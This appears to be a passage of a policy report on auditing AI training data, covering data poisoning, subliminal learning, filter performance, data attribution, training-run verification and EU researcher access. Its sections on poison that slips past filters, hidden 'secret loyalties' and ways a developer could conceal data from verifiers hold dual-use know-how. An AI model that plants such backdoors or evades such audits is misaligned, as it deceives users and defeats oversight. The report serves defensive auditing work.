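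The researchers estimated that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets for $60. They bought a few expired domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, 1,000 altered images among 400 million were enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time.

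Text datasets have a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes regular copies of all its articles, and developers train on those. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but any that is present when Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy. The team estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles into a copy, although limits on editing would probably prevent that in practice.

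They found no evidence that anyone had done any of this. They searched one dataset for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one, which belonged to a domain trader who was showing advertisements.

The team's proposed remedy for image datasets was to publish a cryptographic hash of each file with its link. Anyone who downloads the file can then recompute the hash and discard the file if the two differ. Six datasets adopted this, but it raises many false alarms. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The hash changes whenever a site resizes or recompresses an image, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack.

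An auditor who suspects tampering could use three kinds of record:

| Record | What it can expose | Where an auditor would get it |
|---|---|---|
| A hash from the day someone compiled the list | Any change to the file since then | The public dataset, if it includes hashes; comparing them with the developer's files takes a document sample or full access |
| The ownership history of a domain | A new owner since then | Public registration records, once a domain list shows which sites to look up |
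| The date on which the developer downloaded each page | Whether the developer got the page before or after the change | The developer's own records, with a sample or full access |

Even full access to the dataset helps auditors find poisoning only if the developer kept the hashes of the original pages and the download dates. A category summary contains neither. The EU template asks for the period of a provider's own crawling, but a two-year period won't show whether the crawler copied a site's pages before or after the site changed owners.

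Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so an auditor can compare a developer's copy with the public one to see whether anyone altered it after the crawl. If the page already contained poison when the crawler visited, the two copies will match. Carlini and colleagues point out that the open web has no trusted original to compare with. Ownership records can miss the problem too, since an attacker doesn't need to own the site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that poison can enter through public comment sections, in which case an auditor would see a reputable domain whose owner hasn't changed.

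### Poison that looks wrong and poison that looks right

Anyone who opened one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would see readable text turn into random characters. Software can find such passages because a language model gives them a very low probability. The web also contains plenty of harmless junk, such as damaged files, so an auditor would look for junk that always follows the same phrase. With an index like infini-gram's, they could count how often the phrase occurs and read what comes after it.

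Plausible text that misleads is harder to recognise, and some opponents of AI already produce it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a service called Poison Fountain, which sends crawlers generated text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three researchers read 322 of its documents and found invented facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of them. Examples included syntactically valid code that did the opposite of what it should and fluent prose that named a team that doesn't exist.

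A standard public data-cleaning process passed 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such processes check a document's form, not its correctness. AI models were not a substitute for the human readers either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the three readers scored 0.92 with one another, while six AI models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 with the readers.

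Some of this material has reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents in Common Crawl from three addresses that run Poison Fountain or *tarpits*, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page also got into FineWeb. These numbers are tiny, and the study doesn't show that the pages changed any model, but Carlini and colleagues had found no real case of poisoning three years earlier. Zhang and colleagues knew which addresses to look for because people had posted them on Reddit, so even a domain list would have been enough to find these pages.

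Without a known address, an auditor would have to decide whether a false statement is poison or one of the web's many ordinary mistakes. The same unusual falsehood on many unrelated pages would be a better sign of poisoning, but it could still be a popular myth, so the auditor would need to find out who had published it.

### Data that shows nothing

Some poison has no visible content at all. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no apparent connection with it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, repeated the basic experiment:

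1. They trained a model, the teacher, to prefer a certain animal, such as dogs.
2. They asked the teacher for lists of numbers and discarded every answer that contained anything else.
3. They trained a second model, the student, on the lists.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it named dogs much more often than before.

A reader of this dataset would see only numbers. The trait seems to depend on about a tenth of the tokens, those where a teacher with another preference would have written a different number. To find them, an auditor would need several teachers with different preferences, which a real attacker would not supply.

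Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new kinds of task tested, and showed that a new method could identify and block it. In most experiments, however, the teacher and the student start from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues trained one company's model on another's output, the effect almost disappeared. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites researchers who think the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights.

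Draganov and colleagues produced a version that works between different companies' models. They told a model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that a keyword filter or an AI judge flagged as hinting at the target. One of the remaining examples converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. After training on data from Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the UK in about half of its answers to questions about its favourite things. Models trained on clean data almost never did.

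The main experiments used about as many training examples as a typical fine-tuning set, and all of them came from the biased model. An attacker could not do this by hiding a few pages in Common Crawl. A more realistic attack would be to offer a complete dataset that developers download for post-training.

An auditor may therefore learn more from where such data came from than from reading it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits pass even through faithful paraphrases, and suggests tracking the origin of data and testing the model that wrote it. The EU template helps a little, since providers name the models on the market that generated their synthetic data. But it doesn't require providers to disclose the instructions they gave those models, and an auditor who tested Gemma 3 without those instructions would find nothing unusual.

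### How often filters are right

Several teams have tested filters, measuring how much poison they catch and how much clean data they flag by mistake. Draganov and colleagues tried the same kinds of filter on crude poison and on their own poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three programs that look for unusual text, using 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) covers pictures with captions and reports averages over 19 poisoned datasets.

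| Filter and type of poison | Poison caught | Clean data wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency filter on examples with a nonsense trigger word | 100% | 0.0% |
| AI judge on the same examples | 100% | 6.0% |
| TraceGuard's filter on pictures with captions | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| Best anomaly detector on plausible maths examples | Under 40% | About 1% |
| Word-frequency filter on Draganov and colleagues' data | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
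| AI judge on Draganov and colleagues' data | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |

Other filters in the *TraceGuard* comparison caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% of the poisoned pictures. Most settings of the anomaly detectors caught nothing.

On Draganov and colleagues' data, the filters were about as likely to flag a clean example as a poisoned one. Even when the team told the AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what the target was, the judge caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-4.1 still named the UK in 56% of answers after that filter, and in 44% after another model rewrote every example. A classifier trained on samples of the poison itself stopped one of the four attacks. The team did not formally test whether human readers would do better.

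False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor than for a developer. A developer can delete everything a filter flags, since losing 5% of the clean data does little harm. If a filter catches 98.4% of 250 poisoned documents, four remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model in Souly and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues still say that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document, which makes sense if an attacker plants many more than necessary.

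An auditor has to show which documents are poisoned. Suppose a filter catches all 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The auditor then has to check 100 million documents, of which about one in 400,000 is poisoned. To reduce that to about 10,000 documents, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean document in a million. The experiments are too small to show whether any filter can do that. In one of Draganov and colleagues' tests, an AI judge wrongly flagged none of 1,035 clean examples, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about 0.3%.

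### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

If someone has already seen a model misbehave, an auditor with the data and the model's weights can look for the training examples responsible. This is *data attribution*. One common method scores each training example *z* against a bad answer *q*:

score = *g*(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g*(*z*) is the direction in which training on *z* pushes the model's weights, and *g*(*q*) is the direction that makes the bad answer more likely. The term *H*⁻¹ corrects for the model being more sensitive to changes in some weights than in others. A high score means the two directions roughly agree, so the example probably helped teach the behaviour.

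Results vary widely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested detection methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, starting from a prompt that set off the backdoor. A method based on the model's internal representation of the text identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Methods that compare the directions of weight changes did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. In one set of results in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), about a third of the better methods' top-ranked examples were poisoned, compared with about a tenth of randomly chosen examples.

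Weckbecker and colleagues applied attribution to subliminal learning, where the text gives no clue to the trait it passes on. Training on the 30% of examples with the highest scores was enough to give a Qwen model its full preference for dogs. The method worked less well for elephants, and on Olmo 3 most of the scores for whole examples were close to useless. The team could not explain these differences, so an auditor facing an unknown attack would not know whether the method was working.

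These tests used thousands of fine-tuning examples, and scoring each of 10 billion pretraining documents would take far more computation. Attribution also has to start from a known bad answer, so it suits an investigation after an incident better than a routine audit.

### Using the data and the model together

An auditor with only the model has to guess the trigger, but the dataset can narrow the search. If a trigger has to appear in the poisoned documents, the auditor could collect every odd phrase found in, say, 100 to 10,000 documents and try each one on the model. At 1,000 phrases a second, trying a million would take about 17 minutes, or longer if the auditor tried each one in several kinds of request.

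This approach would work for crude triggers, but not for the file paths that Hu and colleagues used, because those look ordinary and the backdoor also worked for paths that were not in the poisoned documents. It would also miss the secrets that Bouaziz and colleagues planted, because they never appear in the data.

An auditor can test suspicious documents by removing them, training the model again and checking whether the behaviour they are thought to cause disappears. This gives much stronger evidence than an attribution score. It is affordable for a post-training set with thousands of examples, but repeating a large model's pretraining would cost about as much as building the model.

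If the developer has saved versions of the model from each stage of training, the auditor can also check when the behaviour first appeared. That could narrow the search from billions of documents to a few hundred thousand, but it can point to the wrong stage. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the poison was in the pretraining data, but the backdoor hardly worked until clean post-training had taught the model the format of a conversation. An auditor who compared the versions from before and after post-training might therefore blame the clean data.

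### When the developer is the attacker

Most of these checks assume that the developer is honest. Carlini and colleagues say so about their hashes, which would be worthless if the person who compiled the list had poisoned it. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) lists insiders among the likely attackers and calls current methods of tracing poison immature and costly.

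It matters whether the insider is one employee or the company itself. An employee could add examples directly to a post-training set, which is small and doesn't depend on a web crawl. The company would want to know about this, and its records might show who added each file and when. Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of datasets, similar to the public registers of website certificates. A log would reveal that someone had given different users different versions, but not that a dataset was poisoned from the start.

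If the company itself poisoned the data, it could leave the few thousand poisoned examples out of the dataset it gives the auditor. It might not need poisoned data, since it can add hidden instructions to each conversation instead.

The auditor would then depend on testing the model. Draganov and colleagues designed their attack with *secret loyalties* in mind, meaning models that covertly serve someone's interests. They questioned their altered models directly and had an AI judge decide whether something was wrong. The judge flagged models with a constant bias every time, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questioning worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated audit tool, could hardly tell altered models from clean ones.

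Even a clear bias would not prove that the company planted it, because bias can also come from ordinary web text or normal post-training. To show that a company deliberately hid a loyalty, an auditor would probably need its internal messages, its instructions to the people or models that wrote the examples, or an employee willing to talk.

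## How could an auditor know that a disclosure is complete and true?

Most of the checks so far assume that the developer's disclosure is complete and true. A developer could make a false statement or leave something out, and an omission is harder to notice. Website logs, lawsuits and leaks sometimes expose false statements or omissions. To show that nothing is missing, a developer would have to keep records during training that it cannot change afterwards. Researchers have tried this on models with up to 2 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion.

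### Server logs and crawler names

A web server records each request it receives, including the name the visitor gives. EU providers have to name their crawlers, so a website owner can search the logs for those names. Anthropic lists three on its help pages. ClaudeBot collects pages that may go into training, Claude-User fetches a page when someone asks Claude a question, and Claude-SearchBot improves search results. An owner checking for training use would count only ClaudeBot's visits.

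Reddit used its logs this way in its June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson had said in July 2024 that Reddit had been on ClaudeBot's blocklist since May. According to The Decoder, Reddit says its logs show more than 100,000 visits from Anthropic's bots in the months after that statement. Reddit therefore accuses Anthropic of misrepresentation as well as scraping, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026). Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed with Reddit's claims. The figure remains an allegation, since in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether federal copyright law bars the suit, according to Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026).

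A crawler's visit to a page does not prove that the page ended up in the training data, because the developer may have filtered it out later. An absence of visits proves even less, because a crawler can give a false name and a developer can get the same pages from Common Crawl or a data broker. In a separate case, Reddit accuses the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search engine Perplexity of taking its content from Google's search results, which would leave no record on Reddit's own servers. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let most of those claims proceed.

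Website owners also need to have kept their logs. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 covers crawling since March 2024, so an owner who deletes logs after a year could check less than half of that period.

### The model's knowledge and the cut-off date

Under the EU template, providers give the latest date on which they collected data. An auditor can test that date by switching off web search and asking the model about later events. If a provider gives March as the latest date and the model can reliably name the winners of cup finals played in May, the provider must have trained it on newer data. The auditor needs several right answers because one could be a guess. A model guessing between two finalists would be right about half the time, but it would get ten finals in a row right only once in 1,024 attempts.

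The test can't confirm that a date is correct. People keep writing about an event online for years, so a model has usually seen little text about the last few months before its data ends and may not know about a match played in that period. The test also doesn't work on vague wording. Anthropic, for example, has said that some data was collected "up to" a certain date, and a later fact would not contradict that. Even when a model's answer clearly contradicts a disclosure, the auditor can't tell from it what the newer data was.

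### Memorised text, leaks and court records

If a model reproduces a long passage that appears in none of its stated sources, the list of sources is incomplete. An auditor can only check this if the sources are searchable. The Swiss team behind Apertus links to its pretraining datasets, so an auditor could search them all for the passage. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra includes the open web, private datasets and data from professionals, and almost any passage could have come from one of those.

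*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) suggests that dataset owners add *canary tokens* to their data, unique strings that work like copyright traps. If a model completes the token of a dataset that its developer never listed, the auditor has a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

Leaks can show what a company's suppliers do. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that Surge AI, a contractor whose workers helped fine-tune Claude, had left in an open Google Drive folder. It listed more than 120 websites the workers could use and more than 50 they had to avoid, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The approved sources included Bloomberg and Harvard University, and the barred ones included The New York Times and Reddit. Anthropic said the contractor had made the list without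 its involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*.

If that is true, Anthropic could not have disclosed the list, because it did not know about it. An honest summary can therefore be incomplete when a supplier chooses the sources. The spreadsheet is also weak evidence about the finished model, because it shows what the contractor told its workers but not which pages they used or what Anthropic did with their work. The ban on Reddit does not contradict Reddit's lawsuit, because the list covered fine-tuning and the lawsuit is about scraping.

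Companies sometimes reveal sources and later stop mentioning them. Reddit points out in its complaint that Anthropic had named more than 40 Reddit forums as high-quality sources in earlier research. Court records can be more specific. Judge Alsup found that Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books, according to Stocktwits' *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Wins Fair Use Ruling, But Faces Trial Over Book Piracy*. The list of works in the later settlement covers only a small fraction of them.

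By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found no public summary that mentioned a data source involved in a current lawsuit over AI training. This does not prove any summary is false, but it gives an auditor questions to send to the AI Office.

### Records made during training

All of these checks depend on someone else having kept or leaked the right evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that the developer produce the evidence itself. Their method has six steps:

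1. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of every document. It combines the hashes with a short random number to get a single number, the *seed*.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the documents. Changing one character in one document would change the whole order.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.
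4. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and the checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms the starting weights and the order.
5. The verifier tests a sample of the documents, perhaps 1%, against the checkpoints to see whether the model trained on them when the developer says it did.
6. The verifier repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights.

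Step 5 relies on the fact that a model predicts a document best just after training on it. The verifier measures this with the *loss*, which is high when the model predicts text badly:

memorisation = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on this document

If the developer says that it used a document between checkpoints 6 and 7, this score should jump at checkpoint 7. If the score doesn't jump, the developer may have skipped the document or invented the checkpoint.

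The seed prevents a developer from working backwards from the finished model to a false dataset. Without it, a dishonest developer could start from weights already close to the finished model, or write artificial documents that push the weights towards it, and then present a false dataset that really does lead to that model. With the seed, any change to the dataset also changes the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the developer would have to find a combination that works by trial and error.

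Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The new tests took 1.3% as much computing as the training, not counting the re-runs in step 6. They detected invented checkpoints, a record that joined two different training runs, and cases where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the documents it claimed to have used.

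**Added data** is harder to detect, and it matters more for copyright and poisoning. Step 5 does not help, because the verifier cannot test the model on documents the verifier has never seen. Repeating the training helps, because the declared data alone will not produce the saved weights. In one test, the team secretly added computer code equal to 5% of a segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints, and the re-run revealed it. But the verifier first has to choose the right segment. Extra data usually moves the weights farther than normal, which can help identify the segment, but a developer could hide this by leaving an equal amount of declared data out of the training.

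Graphics processors also round numbers slightly differently each time, so even an honest re-run does not exactly match the original. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, so it can miss a small addition to the training data. For these reasons, Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors. It also does not work for *reinforcement learning*, a common part of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts do not exist before training starts.

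### Newer methods

Re-running random segments works like reading a random sample of documents. If a developer invents a share *s* of the segments and the verifier re-runs *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a system in which the developer cannot know in advance which segments the verifier will pick. The developer first publishes a *Merkle root*, a single hash that stands for a large collection. A program computes it by hashing each item, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. Afterwards the developer cannot swap an item without changing the root. The verifier then chooses segments using a random number generated after the root is published. The measurements roughly matched the formula, but the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Checking took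 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained a comparison model.

A Merkle root would be useful for training data even without re-runs. A developer can prove that one document belongs to a collection of 10 billion by showing only about 34 hashes. If developers published a root with each EU summary, a court that later ordered an inspection could confirm that it was inspecting the same dataset. The root would not prove that the developer had trained the model on that dataset.

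*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical system for whole training runs so far. At every update, a program records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer can't insert extra training between them. The program also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main tests, which used several processors, training took at most 19% longer. The system detected added, removed and swapped data with near certainty when the amount changed was as large as poisoning attacks need.

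An auditor can also use the record to check whether a given text was in the training data. Unlike in an ordinary inclusion check, the auditor does not have to take a "no" answer on trust.

The guarantee holds only if the verifier has the model's starting weights and the developer cannot tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma call the second condition an engineering assumption. It is reasonable for a research team that wants to prove its results, but less so for a company with good engineers and a reason to cheat. Special chips could protect the program, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the verifier would then have to trust the chip maker.

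The chance of catching altered data also depends on how an attacker spreads it through training. Liu and Sharma distributed theirs evenly. If each of 250 poisoned documents falls in a different update and the program repeats 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one is 92%. But the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, which would fit into one update of the size Choi and colleagues used. If an attacker put them all in one update, the chance of repeating it would be 1%. It is unclear whether a backdoor would survive this, because Souly and colleagues scattered their documents through training.

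### Proof without showing the data

In Choi and colleagues' proposed method, the verifier sees the data and the weights, which companies guard closely. A *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical certificate that a computation followed certain rules, avoids this because it does not reveal the private inputs. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow because the developer has to account for every intermediate number.

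*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof for training a deep learning model. Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), lets a developer prove that it trained a given model on a dataset it had committed to. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving one training step of a small image model took about 15 minutes.

Proofs now work for language models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for LoRA, a limited form of fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. These proofs could be practical for a small post-training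 dataset, where an attacker inside the company could do a lot of damage. They would not cover anything the model learned before fine-tuning.

Liang and colleagues have the developer prove how well the finished model predicts a text, rather than prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds. This would let an auditor run a membership inference test on a private model without seeing the weights, and the developer could not fake the score. The auditor would still need comparison texts to interpret the score.

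Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof for the pretraining of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published a design for one in June 2026, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The developer would commit to the dataset, the starting weights and the model's structure before training. Devices under the auditor's control would record traffic between the developer's computers, and the auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen training steps. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a prototype would take about three years.

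The design also lets a developer promise in advance that a public classifier will flag no more than a certain share of the dataset. In principle that could limit the amount of state media, although the proof would not catch the classifier's mistakes. The team lists 13 unsolved problems and considers the riskiest to be proving, at a useful scale, that the change to each weight was calculated correctly. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several leading open models.

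### An example: 100,000 missing books

Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, including 100,000 pirated novels that it does not disclose. At 100,000 tokens each, the novels make up 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the data.

If a company trained a model on novels from a pirate library and did not disclose it, the authors' server logs would have no record of the download. The disclosed cut-off date would help only if some of the novels were newer than that date. The model might reproduce passages from a few famous novels, but the company could say that it had bought copies or that the text came from other websites. A lawsuit could uncover the download records if the company had kept them, or an employee could leak them.

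Whether a training record would expose the books depends on what the company did with them:

| What the company does | What would expose the books |
|---|---|
| Commits to the full dataset but leaves the books out of its public summary | A search of the committed data for one of the novels; re-runs would find nothing wrong |
| Mixes the books in throughout training without committing to them | Almost any re-run, if the comparison can detect a 0.1% change in the data |
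| Trains on the books in one short stretch without committing to them | A re-run of part of that stretch |
| Trains on the books first and presents the result as the starting weights | Recomputing the starting weights from the seed |
| Has another model rewrite the books and commits only to the new text | None of the re-runs or proofs |

If the books appear only in a short stretch of training, the verifier's chance of finding them depends heavily on the size of the pieces it re-runs. With updates as large as those in Choi and colleagues' experiment and a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, the whole run would have about 20,000 segments, and the books would fill 20 of them. A verifier that re-ran 200 random segments, or 1% of the training, would have an 18% chance of picking at least one with the books. To reach 95%, it would have to re-run about 3,000 segments, or 15% of the training. If the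 verifier instead re-ran a random 1% of single updates, as Liu and Sharma do, its sample would include about 200 of the 20,000 updates that contained the books, so the same amount of computing would make detection almost certain.

Methods that take the starting weights as given can miss the early training. Liu and Sharma's system would miss the books if the verifier accepted the company's starting weights without knowing where they came from, and so would a proof of fine-tuning. Checking that the weights look random is not enough. Choi and colleagues cite attacks that pass such checks.

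None of these methods would detect the rewritten books, because the company did train the model on the text it committed to. To find them, an auditor would need to know what the other model was trained on. The EU template sometimes requires the company to describe that data, but the auditor would have to trust the description.

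## What speaks against deeper disclosure, and who could be given access?

Publishing training data can expose the people described in it, give rivals an advantage and help attackers. These objections are much weaker if the developer shows the data only to a few people who must keep it confidential. The EU has a procedure for giving researchers confidential access to data from the largest online services, and it will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, and it is unclear whether researchers could use the procedure to ask for training data.

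### Trade secrets

The European Commission designed the EU template to require specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The template therefore requires little information about private datasets and the proportions of the mix.

Open Future replies that large developers all train on much the same public text. This is a good argument for publishing domain lists, but a weaker one for disclosing licensed data, post-training data and the proportions of the mix, where developers probably differ more. A rival could learn more from the Allen Institute's decision to repeat its best web documents than from a list of websites.

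Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had asked for many of these details anyway. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, proposed that providers list every dataset with its owner and its share of the training data. Providers would also disclose whether each licence is exclusive, how their crawlers choose links, and the cut-off scores their filters use. Confidential access is the obvious compromise, because an auditor of state influence needs some of the facts that a company most wants to hide, such as how much text came from each source.

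### Privacy and security

Category summaries and domain lists reveal almost nothing about individuals. The European Commission even expects them to help people exercise their data protection rights, because they show in one place what a company scraped and what it collected from its users.

Document samples, by contrast, can expose private information. The Allen Institute discarded 4.9% of its academic PDFs because they contained private details, so 10,000 random PDFs from before that step would have included about 490 such files. In CommonPool, the public image dataset, 10,000 random images would include about 85 with real faces that the blurring software had missed. Even if anyone could already see these pages on the web, a published sample would preserve them after people delete them, and users' chats with an AI model were never public.

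An inclusion check could leak private details too, even though it shows no documents. Suppose someone knows a line from a private document except for the last four digits of a phone number. They could submit all 10,000 possible endings, and the one that matched would reveal the number. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of queries, or by reporting only roughly how much of a long text is in the data, since a single wrong digit would hardly change that figure.

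Attackers could use detailed disclosures to plan poisoning. Carlini and colleagues showed this by using public lists of image links to work out which expired domains to buy. For text, a domain list would help attackers less than it seems to, because anyone can already look up which sites are in Common Crawl. They would learn more from it about the sites that a company crawls itself. The list would also cover data that the company has already used for training, so attackers could use it only against later models.

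Filter settings are more sensitive, because an attacker who knew a company's exact cut-off scores could rewrite a page until it passed. But keeping the settings secret offers limited protection, since most of the code from Poison Fountain passed a standard cleaning process.

The strongest security argument is against disclosing the complete dataset. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data can be copied endlessly without loss, so nobody can recall it after a leak. Some of it may also be illegal to share, such as the abuse images that Stanford researchers found through LAION-5B. An auditor who searches the data on a controlled machine avoids most of this risk.

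### Lawsuits and costs

Developers worry that disclosure will bring lawsuits, but part of its purpose is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. The European Commission says they need the information to do so. The risk of copyright lawsuits is therefore a weak objection to a law with that purpose.

A better objection is that disclosure penalises honest companies. A company that names a pirate site may face a lawsuit, while a competitor that writes "publicly available data" may avoid one. The legal presumptions proposed in the TRAIN Act, in France and by the European Parliament would reduce the competitor's advantage. Companies that fear lawsuits also have a reason to delete their data, so a duty of deeper disclosure would need to include a duty to keep records, including records of datasets they no longer use.

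Cost is a weaker objection at the summary level, since some of the best grades for public summaries went to small open projects. A start-up with its own crawler would have more work to do than a project that uses public datasets, but counting pages by domain should not be difficult, because a crawler needs the address of each page it visits.

Even a searchable index would be manageable for small firms. An infini-gram index of 200 billion tokens would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The costs of lawyers, secure machines and staff to supervise visitors are harder to reduce. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a threshold below which developers would not have to report their datasets.

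### Who chooses the auditor?

If a developer shows its data only in confidence, the public depends on whoever gets access. The table compares three existing arrangements with a proposal for private auditors.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | What the public can read | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers apply, and a national regulator approves or rejects them | The researchers' results, free of charge | Largely the researchers' institutions; the company pays for any mediation |
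| Inspection during a lawsuit | Each side hires its own experts | Court filings, often with parts blacked out | The parties |
| The EU's AI Office | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts | Probably little beyond formal decisions | Presumably the Commission |
| Private auditors | Usually the company, under proposed rules against shopping for a favourable one | A summary or redacted report | Usually the company |

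The arrangement also affects which harms an auditor can report. Experts in a copyright lawsuit look for their clients' works and have no reason to look for state propaganda, while the AI Office will not check for individual works.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online services. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request these companies' internal data to study *systemic risks*, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or public security. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure:

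1. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They have to show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project and can protect the data. They also disclose their funding, explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base normally decides within 80 working days.
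3. If it approves, it sends the company a request that sets the deadline and the terms of access, and publishes an overview.
4. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data or if sharing it would create significant vulnerabilities.
5. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

In the AI Act template, the Commission protected trade secrets by requiring less detail. Under the DSA, commercial concerns can lead to stricter conditions, such as making researchers work on a secure system, but they are not grounds for automatic refusal. The DSA's approach seems better for training data because the auditor still gets the facts.

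Regulators had received 49 applications under the procedure by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a talk on 16 September, the researcher Katrin Weller said that regulators had not yet approved any, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

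*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected request for TikTok data. The researchers wanted to study how paid political content had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025, and were rejected on 19 February. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was not binding, and the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. The application failed on five of seven counts. The researchers could not even prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

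*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* concludes that Article 40 of the Act is a legal procedure with a much higher burden of proof than a grant application. A university's lawyers, data protection officers and security staff all have to help, which favours large, rich institutions. Everyone else faces a circular problem, because grants require access to data but seeking access requires money.

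The Commission has been firmer about publicly accessible data, which a separate rule, Article 40(12), also opens to researchers outside universities. Tech Policy Press reports that the Commission found, in its decision against the social network X, that charging for access unlawfully restricts research. Training data is not public, so that decision would not directly help someone audit it.

### Could researchers request ChatGPT's training data?

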